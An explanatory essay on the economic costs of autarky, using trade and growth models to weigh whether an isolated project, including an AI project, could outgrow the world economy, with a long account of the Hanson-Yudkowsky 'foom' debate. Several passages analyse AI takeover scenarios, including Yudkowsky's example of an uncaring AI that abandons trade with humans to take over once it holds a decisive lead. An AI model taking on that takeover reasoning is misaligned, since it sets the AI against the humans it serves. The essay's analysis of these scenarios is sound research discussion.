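# Autarky costs and why isolated projects rarely outgrow the world economy

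## What it would mean for an isolated project to outgrow the world

A household, firm or country is in autarky when it makes everything it uses and trades with no one. Economists have long held that autarky keeps people poor. In *Dreams of Autarky*, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) applied this point to the future. He argued that a group that cuts itself off from the world economy, or relies only on its own advances, gives up other people's goods and ideas, and so should grow more slowly than the open world around it. Hanson was answering forecasts in which a small country or a large company makes a sudden technical advance, uses it to make further advances, and grows until it can take over everything. The advance might come in self-improving software, tiny general-purpose factories or space settlement.

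To outgrow the world, an isolated project would have to grow faster than the rest of the world until it produced more than half of world output. The difficulty depends partly on the project's starting size and partly on the economic cost of isolation.

### What trade adds

Suppose that two countries, North and South, have 100 workers each and want only grain and cloth. In a year, a worker in North can produce 10 tonnes of grain or 10 bolts of cloth, while a worker in South can produce 2 tonnes or 6 bolts. North's workers are better at both jobs, but North can still gain from trade because the two countries give up different amounts of grain to make cloth. North gives up a tonne of grain for each bolt it weaves, and South gives up only a third of a tonne. Economists therefore say that South has a comparative advantage in cloth and North has one in grain.

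With the border closed, each country puts half its workers into each trade. When the border opens, all of South's workers weave, and North moves 20 of its weavers into the fields. North then sells South 150 tonnes of grain for 250 bolts of cloth.

| | Grain, closed | Cloth, closed | Grain, trading | Cloth, trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 500 | 500 | 550 | 550 |
| South | 100 | 300 | 150 | 350 |
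| Both | 600 | 800 | 700 | 900 |

Each country gets 50 more of each good from the same 200 workers with the same skills. If the border closes again, North loses an eleventh of what it consumed. South, which had been importing all its grain, loses a third of its grain and a seventh of its cloth.

The example holds skill fixed, but in practice specialization changes skill. Hanson argues that specialists who work close together are far better at improving their specialty, and that this is why shipping goods across the world is worth the seemingly extravagant cost.

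### Why ideas differ from goods

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) builds a theory of growth on the difference between rival and nonrival goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else from using it, as when a family eats a tonne of grain. It is nonrival if any number of people can use it at once, as farmers can with a better way of growing grain. Designs, formulas and software are also nonrival. A skill is rival, even a purely mental one such as the ability to add, because it belongs to a person who can be in only one place, and training a second person takes as much effort as training the first.

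In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering to design a 20-megabyte disk drive. It then builds a factory for 10 million dollars, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year, which hold 2 trillion bytes in total (the paper mistakenly says "megabytes"). To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no more engineering, because both factories can use the same design. Suppose the firm also doubles the engineering to 20,000 hours, and this produces a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories can make. Doubling every input then triples output to 6 trillion bytes. A design costs the same to create however many factories use it, so it is worth more in a larger market.

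A nonrival good can still be excludable, which is Romer's term for a good whose owner can stop others from using it. A firm can make a computer program excludable by encrypting it or by going to court. Exclusion is seldom complete, because other engineers can take a product apart, hire someone who worked on it, or simply learn that such a product is possible. Their benefit is a knowledge spillover, a gain to one party from research that another party paid for. In Romer's model, each new design creates a spillover by making all later researchers more productive, and the inventor collects nothing for that benefit.

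### Three kinds of isolation

Isolation can mean refusing other people's goods, refusing their ideas, or withholding one's own ideas. A country that bans imports may still translate every foreign textbook. Another may trade freely in wheat and timber but ban foreign books. A guild may buy its materials abroad but forbid its masters to emigrate.

The costs differ too. A country that refuses foreign goods loses the gains in the table above. Refusing foreign ideas is worse in one respect, because the country must pay to repeat the research or go without a design that, once published, it could have copied for almost nothing. Withholding its own ideas costs the country much less, and most of the loss falls on outsiders.

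A laboratory practicing selective secrecy buys its machines and electricity on the open market, recruits from universities and reads every journal, but publishes nothing and keeps its most valuable techniques private. It is isolated only in that it withholds its own ideas, so it still gets all the gains from buying what others make more cheaply. Because ideas are nonrival, it knows everything the rest of the world has published plus its own secrets, while its rivals know only what is published. On this description, the laboratory has more ideas to draw on than anyone outside it, and much of the dispute about isolated projects is over whether the description is right.

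This may be too generous. Outsiders cannot correct or extend a method they have never seen, so the laboratory loses the improvements they would have published. It also earns nothing from selling or licensing what it hides, and rivals may start to hide their own work in return. Romer's distinction between designs and skills matters too, because the laboratory cannot learn from journals what specialists elsewhere know how to do but have not written down. How much the laboratory loses in these ways is an empirical question. Hanson treats dependence on the rest of the world as a single quantity, so he does not separate these losses from those of giving up trade.

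### Lower income and slower growth

An economy can be poorer than its neighbours and still grow as fast as they do. Imagine two countries with equal incomes, both growing at 3% a year. One closes its border, loses a fifth of its income at once, and then continues to grow at 3%. A century later it is still a fifth behind. Suppose instead that closing the border doesn't reduce income at first but cuts growth to 2%. The country is then a fifth behind after about 23 years and 62% behind after a century.

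The static gains from trade are the one-time rise in income from buying what others make more cheaply, as North and South do. The dynamic gains build up over time, as trade changes how much people invest, how hard firms compete and how quickly ideas spread. The faster growth they bring need not be permanent. A country that opens up may grow faster for thirty years and then return to its old growth rate at a higher income. During those thirty years, the effect looks just like a permanent rise in growth.

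Chad Jones recalls in *New ideas about new ideas* (2018) that when Romer began work in the early 1980s, economists usually thought that nothing else in the economy could influence productivity growth. On that view, closing a border could lower income but could not slow long-run productivity growth. Romer then built a model in which research responds to incentives and a larger market raises the rate of growth as well as the level of income.

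### The arithmetic of catching up

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast in October that world output would pass 128 trillion dollars in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). In April, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) put world output at 126.3 trillion for 2026 and 118.2 trillion for 2025. The World Bank's figure for 2025, in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, is almost the same, at 118.35 trillion.

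The rest of the world produces about 1,280 times as much as a project with an output of 100 billion dollars a year. Output here means value added, which is what gross domestic product counts, so spending 100 billion dollars on other firms' equipment does not count as producing that much.

Let R be the ratio of the rest of the world's output to the project's, and let d be the project's advantage in continuous growth rate, the rate for growth that compounds at every instant. After t years the ratio has shrunk to R × e^(−dt). It reaches 1, the point at which the project makes half of everything, when

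t = ln(R) / d.

The natural logarithm of 1,280 is about 7.15, so with a growth advantage of 30 percentage points (d = 0.30), the project needs about 24 years. The IMF expects the world to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), so the project would have to grow by about 39% a year for all 24 years. To finish in three years, it would have to grow 10.9-fold a year relative to everyone else. If the rest of the world stood still, that would mean going from 100 billion dollars to 1.1 trillion in the first year, nearly 12 trillion in the second and 128 trillion in the third.

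| Starting output | Rest of world is larger by | Years needed, 3-point advantage | Years needed, 30-point advantage | Yearly growth relative to the rest, to finish in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion dollars | 1,280 times | 238 | 24 | 10.9-fold |
| 1 trillion dollars | 127 times | 161 | 16 | 5.0-fold |
| 32.6 trillion dollars (the United States) | 2.9 times | 36 | 3.6 | 1.4-fold |

Starting size matters less than one might expect. A project that begins ten times larger saves under eight years at a 30-point advantage. The growth advantage matters a great deal, and so it makes a large difference which kind of loss isolation brings. If s is the share of output that the project loses once and for all by isolating itself, and c is the amount by which isolation slows its growth, the time becomes

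t = [ln(R) + ln(1/(1 − s))] / (d − c).

Suppose the 100-billion-dollar project loses a fifth of its output on the day it becomes isolated. If it still grows 30 points faster than the world economy, this delays its catching up by about nine months. If it instead loses no output but isolation takes 5 points off its growth, it needs almost 29 years to catch up, nearly five more than with the full 30-point advantage. If isolation takes off all 30 points, it never catches up. Losing the static gains from trade, even large ones, could therefore hardly stop a project that had found a way to grow 30 points faster than everyone else, but losing the dynamic gains could.

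Fast growth alone is also not enough, because R does not change if the whole world speeds up together. By Hanson's figures, the world economy doubled about every fifteen years over the last century or so, compared with every thousand years before the industrial revolution, and Hanson thinks growth could speed up again. To outgrow the world, the project has to gain from its discoveries while others do not, or at least gain much sooner.

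### The argument in steps

Hanson's essay does not number its premises. Set out so that evidence can bear on each of them, they are roughly these.

1. Specialization and trade account for much of modern income, so a unit that makes everything for itself gets far less from the same people and materials. Estimates of what countries lose when trade stops bear on this directly.

2. Advances in one place depend on advances in others. Hanson's example is the design of smaller computer chips, which keeps getting harder but which a richer world can afford to spend more on. Hanson adds that when regions were isolated from one another the smaller ones grew more slowly, and offers no figures for it. If the premise is true, people with access to more of the world's ideas should improve their techniques faster.

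3. An isolated project really does lose that access. This is plainly so for a country that shuts out foreign books. For a secret laboratory that reads everything, it is true only so far as secrecy also cuts off corrections, collaborators and unwritten skill.

4. No technology makes up for the loss. Such a technology would have to be autonomous, in that progress in it depended only on advances in the same field, which a small group could go on producing at will. It would also have to be powerful enough that this progress alone let the group take over the world. Hanson knew of none that fitted, and a single clear case would overturn the premise.

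5. Whatever makes small isolated groups more capable does the same for small groups that trade, so general progress does not favour isolation. This fails if the isolated group can keep the new tool to itself for long enough.

If all five hold, c is usually larger than d, and the isolated project falls further behind each year. This is not always so, because Hanson grants that a high degree of autarky is physically possible and asks only whether people will find it worth the cost. A government or company might still choose isolation for security, knowing that it will grow more slowly.

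## The dispute between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Hanson thinks that forecasters expect too much self-sufficiency because of how people used to live. Until a few centuries ago, most people belonged to small tribes that made nearly everything they used, and Hanson suspects that people still picture the future this way. He sees the same habit in plans for space colonies that import almost nothing and in hopes for software that needs no help from people. David Blenkinsop (1999), in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, a mailing-list reply to the first draft, suggested instead that any complicated situation is easier to think about if one ignores distant connections. Neither explanation shows that any particular forecast is wrong.

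Hanson also considered which costs each technology would leave in place. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the engineer Eric Drexler envisions desktop "nanofactories" that would assemble whatever a data file specified from common elements such as carbon and silicon. Hanson put manufacturing at about 15% of GDP, and the physical capital it uses at about 5%. Control over atoms would directly reduce only the cost of that capital. To make the rest cheap, a single device would also have to handle quality control, waste and errors without human help, which would take far better AI than existed in 1999. Firms also pay to invent, retool and market their products, as Hanson had pointed out in *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology* (1996). He grants that such a factory is physically possible. His objection is about cost, so it weakens as automation gets cheaper.

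In late 2008 Hanson argued over these questions with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement. In another 1999 message, Hanson had already agreed with a correspondent that a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a large corporation. Yudkowsky had in mind a single AI program that might go from unnoticed to unstoppable within weeks.

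### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which has found a set of tools each useful for improving the others. The firm sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, using better tools to make better tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

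The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would speed up the building of further tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start in the most powerful technology of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thinks this was because a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

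Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have carried out the UberTool plan, but gave a different reason. Engelbart's tools made typing and editing faster but did not help with the hard thinking. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is typing and editing, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a number k measures how much further improvement each improvement sets off. If k is above 1, each round of improvement is bigger than the last. If k is below 1, the process dies out. For example, a 50% gain that leads to a further 10% and then 1% raises productivity to 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01, or about 1.67 times its original level.

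He added a point that favors Hanson's side. A firm that makes only 1% of the progress it uses can apply a private tool only to that 1%, so a 50% improvement speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. Under the earlier catch-up formula, growth of 3% a year would become 3.015%, and a project that starts with 100 billion dollars of output would need about 48,000 years to match the rest of the world. If the firm made all its own progress, the same tool would raise growth to 4.5% and cut that time to about 480 years, but the firm would have to do all the research that the world now does for it.

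Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about ordinary firms but disagreed about whether an AI could replace the outside researchers and suppliers that such firms rely on. Engelbart's failure is weak evidence on that question because his tools did not replace anyone's thinking and he showed them to the public.

### A factory that supplies itself

In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky turned to physical inputs, noting that Engelbart had to get chips from a chip maker and electricity from a power company, and could not improve either. A nanofactory that could copy itself and build its own solar cells "swallows its own supply chain", so it could use any improvement in its designs to improve itself directly. Yudkowsky guessed that someone who received a nanofactory with a library of advanced designs could perhaps take over the world, but that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not, because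 nobody had the chip factories to make more.

Even so, he was willing to believe that nanotechnology would arrive gradually. A production system might make 25%, 50% or 99% of its own parts (a share known as its closure) and still need to buy one expensive chip. If twenty-five countries were racing and shared some of their results, no country would suddenly have self-copying factories while the others had nothing close. Designs also need debugging, which in software already takes millions of programmers around the world.

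Yudkowsky worried more about machines that do research. He imagined several teams trying to run copies of human minds, or "uploads", on nanocomputers at 10,000 times human speed. The first team to succeed has a clock-time lead of one day, meaning that a follower needs a day to reach the point where the leader is now, but at that speed the uploads do about 27 years of thinking in a day. In the first hour they do more than a year of thinking, which they use to raise their speed to 100,000 times human. In the second hour they do another 11 years. Yudkowsky did not expect this particular future, but used it to argue that races become less stable as each project does more of its own work.

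The story assumes that very fast computers will already exist when the first usable uploads appear. If the first uploads ran at a hundredth of human speed, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, a one-day lead would give no special advantage. Hanson questioned a different assumption, that automated production would also be local. Different groups could each automate one step and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky answered that computers did their own hard calculations, even though sending the data to distant specialized processors would have cost very little. That was broadly true in 2008. Today most people who use a large AI model send their questions to specialized chips in a distant data centre, so the example now supports Hanson's view.

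### Total tech wars and the three landscapes

Hanson's next post, "Total Tech Wars", warned about how people talk about such races. If each side believes that the other will accept nothing short of total victory, neither will share anything and both will put all they have into getting there first, which makes the belief true. Every big technology lets some people win more than others, so Hanson asked why this one should lead to war when most don't. He hoped that firms would seek ordinary profits and be willing to depend on one another because they expected other firms to do the same. He added that governments have wasted a great deal on races they thought their region had to win.

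Yudkowsky replied that whether one project can win everything depends on the technology, and he described three possible landscapes.

| Landscape | If projects keep advances secret | If projects share advances |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody can dominate | Nobody can dominate |
| Somewhat steep | One project pulls ahead and dominates | The leader makes only a small part of the progress and cannot dominate |
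| Cliffs, or progress that is hard to share | One project can dominate | One project may still dominate, after one more discovery or by leaving the group |

Fear of a race can create the race only in the middle landscape. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged in that landscape and put AI in the third. Hanson answered that anyone who thinks AI is far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needs a very good argument, and that he had not yet seen one.

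The third landscape includes a project that leaves the sharing group and turns to selective secrecy, while still reading what the others publish. Yudkowsky's own arithmetic about Engelbart implies that if outsiders make 99% of the progress a project uses, the project gains very little by hiding its 1%. Leaving helps only if the project's own research is a large part of the total or keeps compounding. If the others stop publishing in response, everyone is in the kind of race that Hanson warned about.

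Yudkowsky expected an AI with no concern for people to stop trading with them as soon as it could win. He gave it a payoff of 10 for trading and 1,000 for taking over the universe. These invented numbers illustrate only what such an AI would do with a decisive lead, not whether it would get one. In the technical report that ends the book, he also described an incentive to sell. Stephen King sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers because it would earn nothing in a drawer. An AI developer has the same reason to sell its discoveries, unless it can turn one into overwhelming power before anyone else makes the same discovery.

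### Whether AIs can trade improvements

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky put AI in the third landscape mainly because, he argued, each AI would store concepts in its own internal format. Two AIs that saw the same apple could not simply hand each other what they had learned about it. Programs with different designs would have the same trouble exchanging improvements to their code. A researcher in 2008 could get a database of chess games but could not buy ready-made understanding to plug into a new program. AIs good enough to translate for one another would be good enough to do AI research, and by then one of them might already be far ahead. Even if AIs did trade freely, nobody could install their improvements in a human brain, so humans would be like a country in which no one can invest.

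In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson answered that almost every technology begins in a confusing variety of forms and then settles on a few. Visionaries build incompatible systems, while companies with customers try much harder to follow standards. People who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can share their improvements.

On this question Hanson has been mostly right. Nearly all leading language models use some version of the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Engineers still usually cannot copy a skill directly from one trained model into a different one, so Yudkowsky was right about internal formats. But models can pass on much of what they have learned as text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek gave models made by Alibaba and Meta much of the reasoning skill of its own R1 model by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared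 with R1. Different designs did little to prevent this transfer, but secrecy would do more, because a rival can learn this way only from a model whose answers it can see.

Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson to the truth about generality. He doubted that there would be an economy of narrow AIs, each as good as a human at one job, because a skill such as biology research draws on abilities that serve many other jobs. The leading models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen, are general systems, but they come from large companies. Yudkowsky had thought a small organization could beat Google to human-level AI, a view that a critic in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* found puzzling.

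Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument over trading rested on a disagreement about where an AI's ability comes from. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many smaller pieces it accumulates. If most progress comes from content that developers share, one developer can't easily get far ahead. Even twenty deep insights into architecture, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its power by only about a million (2^20), which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough for a takeover. In its notes of a conversation with him, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) suggested that a few insights might instead produce a very good learner, which would then acquire the content for itself.

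Large language models have borne out much of that suggestion. Hanson was too dismissive in 2008 when he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. But he had also said that an AI would need to inherit big chunks of human knowledge, and these models are trained largely on text that people wrote. Because much of that text and the basic architecture are public, several companies have been able to build similar systems at around the same time.

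A new kind of AI could end this convergence. In *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes bases his case for a sudden local takeoff on a much more powerful approach that nobody has found yet. He concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go unnoticed for years, but gives exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. But both were easy to copy once other people had seen them, so they give little support to the idea that a discoverer could keep a lead.

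### Why the leading nation does not pull away

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky addressed a difficulty for his view. If knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, the country that knows most should move further ahead every year. He answered that knowledge spreads across borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import what other countries had already worked out. Human ancestors, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because useful new human genes could not spread to chimpanzees. An AI project whose improvements stay inside it would be in the same position as those human ancestors.

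This fits Hanson's view that each region's advances depend on advances elsewhere. Hanson focused on what a project loses when it cannot use other people's ideas, while Yudkowsky focused on what it gains when others cannot use its own. The comparison of China and Australia doesn't prove much by itself, since a poor country can also grow quickly by building roads and factories, and many have not caught up. A better case is the Americas before 1492, which had almost no contact with Europe and Asia and were far behind them in technology. Yudkowsky would expect a wide gap between regions that could not share ideas, and Hanson would expect the smaller region to be behind.

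It is uncertain how well a project could keep its ideas from rivals. A reader of the 2025 essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs did all the sensitive work, because no human would know anything worth stealing. Even then, rivals could learn from any product the project sold.

Neither man has changed sides. Open Philanthropy recorded in 2016 that Hanson still thought a sudden takeoff implausible because intelligence is so complex. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, since people would understand the problem better later. By 2013, Hanson's argument about standards and the example of open-source chess programs, which had improved faster by sharing algorithms, had persuaded Yudkowsky that a world of many AIs rising together was "not completely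 unthinkable". He still expected one AI to pull ahead, mostly because he thought the returns from self-improvement would be very large. He wrote that if a simple trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, rivals would be unlikely to find it in that time, even if everyone had shared freely until then, though he didn't find a trick that powerful plausible himself.

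## Growth models: why more people and more shared ideas matter

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected a region without access to other people's ideas to fall behind, but neither worked out how far. Growth theory gives an estimate from a few assumptions about how research works.

### The production of ideas

Let A be the stock of ideas a society can use. Economists usually measure it by productivity, so doubling A lets the same workers and machines produce twice as much. Let L be the number of researchers, and suppose first that each adds a fixed amount δ to the stock every year. Together they add δ × L a year, provided they never duplicate one another's work. Duplication means that doubling L less than doubles the new ideas, so economists raise L to a power a, which is 1 without duplication and lower with it.

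Existing ideas also affect the search for new ones. They can help, as calculus helped engineers. But people tend to find the easiest ideas first, which leaves harder ones for their successors. A second power, p, captures the balance. It is positive if old ideas help on the whole and negative if they leave researchers with a harder job. The full formula is

dA/dt = δ × L^a × A^p,

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

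g = δ × L^a × A^(p−1).

In Romer's 1990 model both a and p equal 1, so A drops out and g is δ × L. A country with 1% of the world's researchers that shuts out everyone else's ideas grows at 1% of the world's rate. If the world grows at 2% a year, after a century it is about seven times as productive, while the country is only 2% more productive, and the gap widens indefinitely.

Romer also let skilled people choose between research and manufacturing, which makes size matter even more. When two identical closed economies merge, a larger fraction of their skilled people go into research, and growth more than doubles. If an economy has too few skilled people, nobody does research and it doesn't grow. Romer concluded that a huge population was no substitute for trade, because growth depends on access to educated people, and gave China and India as examples. As evidence that wider markets encourage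 invention, he cited the historian Kenneth Sokoloff, who found that patenting in American counties rose sharply after a new canal or dredged river connected them to water transport. These waterways carried people and news as well as goods, so his finding doesn't show which of these increased patenting.

Romer admitted that setting p at exactly 1 was "more like an assumption than a result". The assumption also implies that growth should speed up whenever the number of researchers rises. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that this had not happened in the industrial countries. Jones kept Romer's formula but let p be less than 1.

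Growth can then be steady only if L^a rises exactly as fast as A^(p−1) falls. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the first rises at a × n and the second falls at (1 − p) × g. Setting the two equal gives

g = a × n / (1 − p).

The formula no longer includes the number of researchers, only its growth rate. So a closed country whose research force grows as fast as the world's eventually grows as fast as the world. It stays poorer, with A at a fraction s^(a/(1−p)) of the world's level, where s is its share of the world's researchers. With a = 1 and p = −2, a country with 1% of the researchers settles at 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%, of the world's level. This is far more than 1% because the country is working on easier problems, which the rest of the world solved long ago.

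However, the country takes a very long time to settle. Suppose the number of researchers in the world grows by 4.5% a year, so that A grows by 1.5%. When the country closes, it has the same knowledge as the rest of the world but only a hundredth of the researchers, so its growth immediately drops from 1.5% to 0.015%. In Jones's model, growth takes about a century to recover to even half the world's rate.

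| Years after closing | Country's A as a share of the world's, Romer (p = 1) | The same, Jones (p = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 86% |
| 50 | 48% | 49% |
| 100 | 23% | 28% |
| 200 | 5% | 22% |

Economists have argued for thirty years over which model is right, but for the first fifty years after a border closes it hardly matters.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known estimates of p come from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers, adjusted for what researchers are paid. In the United States, research productivity fell by 5.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, so the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Dividing this rate of decline by the growth rate of productivity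 gives 1 − p = 3.4, so p is −2.4. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take a figure from the version published in 2020 that implies a p of about −2.1. With these values, the country with 1% of the researchers would settle at 26% or 23% of the world's level instead of 22%.

For computer chips, by contrast, 1 − p is only 0.2, because performance grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7%. A closed country with half of the world's chip researchers would settle at 0.5^5, or 3%, of the world's level. At 35% growth a year, that puts it about ten years behind. In Jones's model, a closed country's lag is always the time its research force needs to grow as large as the world's is now. Chip research grows by about 7% a year in this calculation, so a country with half of the researchers would need about ten years, and one with 1% would need 66.

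The comparison also implies that a project shutting out foreign ideas can lose at most the growth those ideas were supplying. Across the whole economy, that is about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would hardly slow a project that had found its own way to grow 30 points faster than everyone else. In a field like chips, where nearly all of a small group's progress comes from outsiders, the loss could be almost 35 points a year.

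Not everyone accepts these estimates. Bloom and colleagues measured ideas by their effect on output, so anything else that slowed growth would look like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) instead matched American firms to their patents. Patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that increased its research spending by 1% got 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end. Growth in firms' patents predicted growth in their sales per worker as well as before, but the growth not explained by their own patents had shrunk. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, but the increases were similar when the researchers counted only citations by other firms or breakthrough patents.

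*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) also concludes from Census Bureau data that ideas are not getting harder to find. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell said that Bessen explains slow growth by arguing that more and more research goes into taking customers from an existing product, which can make the inventor rich while adding little to output.

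If these critics are right, p is higher than Bloom and colleagues thought, and that makes isolation more harmful. A closed country loses little only when ideas quickly become harder to find, since that slows down everyone ahead of it. But Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may now be learning less from one another's ideas, in which case a firm that cut itself off would lose less.

### Trading goods and sharing ideas

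In *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, Luis Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1991) separately analyzed how trade in goods and the flow of ideas affect growth. They modeled two identical closed economies and opened the border first to goods and then to ideas. The effects on growth depend on what inputs research requires.

Suppose research needs only skilled people and existing ideas. When two similar countries open their border to goods, a new machine has twice as many customers, so inventing one pays twice as well. But factories can now use machines from both countries, which raises the pay of skilled people there by just as much. Nobody has a new reason to move from the factory to the laboratory, so income jumps once and growth stays the same. Growth speeds up only when ideas cross the border too, because each researcher can then build on twice as many designs.

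If research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, trade in goods is enough to raise growth, because laboratories can buy machines invented abroad and inventors can sell to twice as many customers. Sharing ideas across borders adds nothing further, since in this version of the model existing ideas help researchers only through the machines that embody them.

Most research depends partly on shared ideas and partly on equipment. A mathematician needs colleagues and a library, while a particle physicist needs magnets, detectors and computers from hundreds of suppliers. A closed country that read all published research might keep up in mathematics for a long time, but it would soon fall behind in physics.

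In a companion paper, Rivera-Batiz and Romer studied what happens when regions that trade freely put up barriers. In their model, barriers between similar regions, such as Europe and North America, always lowered worldwide growth. The effect is less certain between dissimilar regions, because trade can draw skilled people out of research as well as into it.

### Regions separated by rising seas

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on whole economies, but the end of the last ice age produced something close to one. About 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Old World of Africa, Asia and Europe off from the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. *Population growth and technological change* (Kremer, 1993) uses this separation to test whether regions with more people advance faster.

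Kremer combined Romer's formula, with p = 1, with the assumption that before modern times better technology led to more people rather than higher incomes. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast, and so grows twice as fast. Kremer found that the world's population had followed roughly this pattern for most of the past million years. Trammell warns that such old population data are very sketchy. He also doubts that one can compare them with modern estimates of p, because growth used to mean more people living in much the same way and now mostly means new and better products.

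The regions had similar tools when they were separated, and the larger ones had room for more people. If Kremer's model is right, the larger regions should have been ahead in technology when Europeans reached the others. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his ranking for 1500, which puts the Old World first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering, and finally Tasmania, which lacked the mainland's boomerangs and bone tools. By Kremer's figures, the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03.

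The model predicts this order, but four regions make a very small sample. Larger regions also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals. Eurasia had most of the large animals that people have domesticated, so it might have come first even with fewer inventors. Tasmania fits only if one looks at tools, because its population density, with about 4,000 people on 68,000 square kilometres, was at least as high as Kremer's figure for the mainland.

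Tasmanians seem to have lost techniques as well as failing to gain them. Archaeologists have found bone tools at older Tasmanian sites, but none from the last 3,000 years or so before Europeans arrived. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) reprints an account of anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2004 explanation. In Henrich's model, people learn a difficult skill by copying the best practitioner they can find. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few, by luck or talent, are better. If one learner in a thousand surpasses the teacher, a group with 4,000 learners produces four such people each generation, while a group with 200 produces one only every five generations, and the skill decays in between. Henrich concluded that Tasmania's population had at some point become too small to keep its more complex skills.

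The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on their environment, and that Tasmania's were about what its mild climate required. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that there is little evidence for a link between population and complex tools among such groups, or for the assumption that learners pick out and copy the best practitioner. Kremer listed fire-making among the techniques Tasmanians lacked, but Beth Gott pointed out in 2002 that colonists' failure to record Tasmanians making fire doesn't prove they couldn't.

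The even smaller population of Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, died out, according to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*. Nobody knows why, so it is weak evidence. Henrich's explanation applies only to skills that people must learn from one another in person. A society with writing can preserve a design for centuries without anyone practising it, so a modern country that closed its borders would be much more likely to stagnate than to lose technology it already had.

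### Why small countries are not poor

Denmark is about as rich as the United States, although it has less than 2% as many people. With p = −2 and the same proportion of researchers, a closed Denmark would have only about a quarter of American productivity, because it would have far fewer researchers.

Natalia Ramondo, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Milagro Saborío-Rodríguez (2016) found that trade alone doesn't explain why a country as small as Denmark is nearly as rich per person as the United States. In *Trade, Domestic Frictions, and Scale Effects*, they calculated that a standard trade model puts Denmark's income per person at 40% of the American level, when the real figure was 94%. They attributed the error to the model's assumption that trade within a country costs nothing. When they divided countries into regions and added the cost of trading between those regions, the United States lost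 much of the benefit of its size, and the prediction for Denmark rose to 81%. Ideas that Danes pick up from abroad could account for some of the remaining gap.

This reply answers the objection to the models but slightly weakens the case against isolation. If even the United States is not a single pool of people and ideas, the world economy is much less of one. Suppose a typical open country can draw on only a quarter of the world's researchers. A closed country with 1% of the total then has 4% as many as its open competitors, and settles at 34% of their level instead of 22%. Denmark is not evidence about closed economies, since Danish firms buy and sell all over the world and Danish scientists read the same journals as everyone else.

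### Secrecy as a reason to invent

These models treat the spread of ideas as a pure gain. Romer assumed that every researcher has free access to all existing knowledge, though he mentioned that one could make other assumptions about secrecy. In his model, a patent brings the inventor a monopoly profit, which pays for the research, while the idea still spreads.

Without some such protection, a firm may have no reason to invent anything. Suppose that a design costs 10 million dollars and earns 3 million a year until competitors copy it. At an interest rate of 5%, two years of those profits are worth 5.7 million dollars today, so the firm loses money. Five years of profits are worth 13.3 million. The design is worth developing only if the firm can keep it to itself for at least about three years and eight months.

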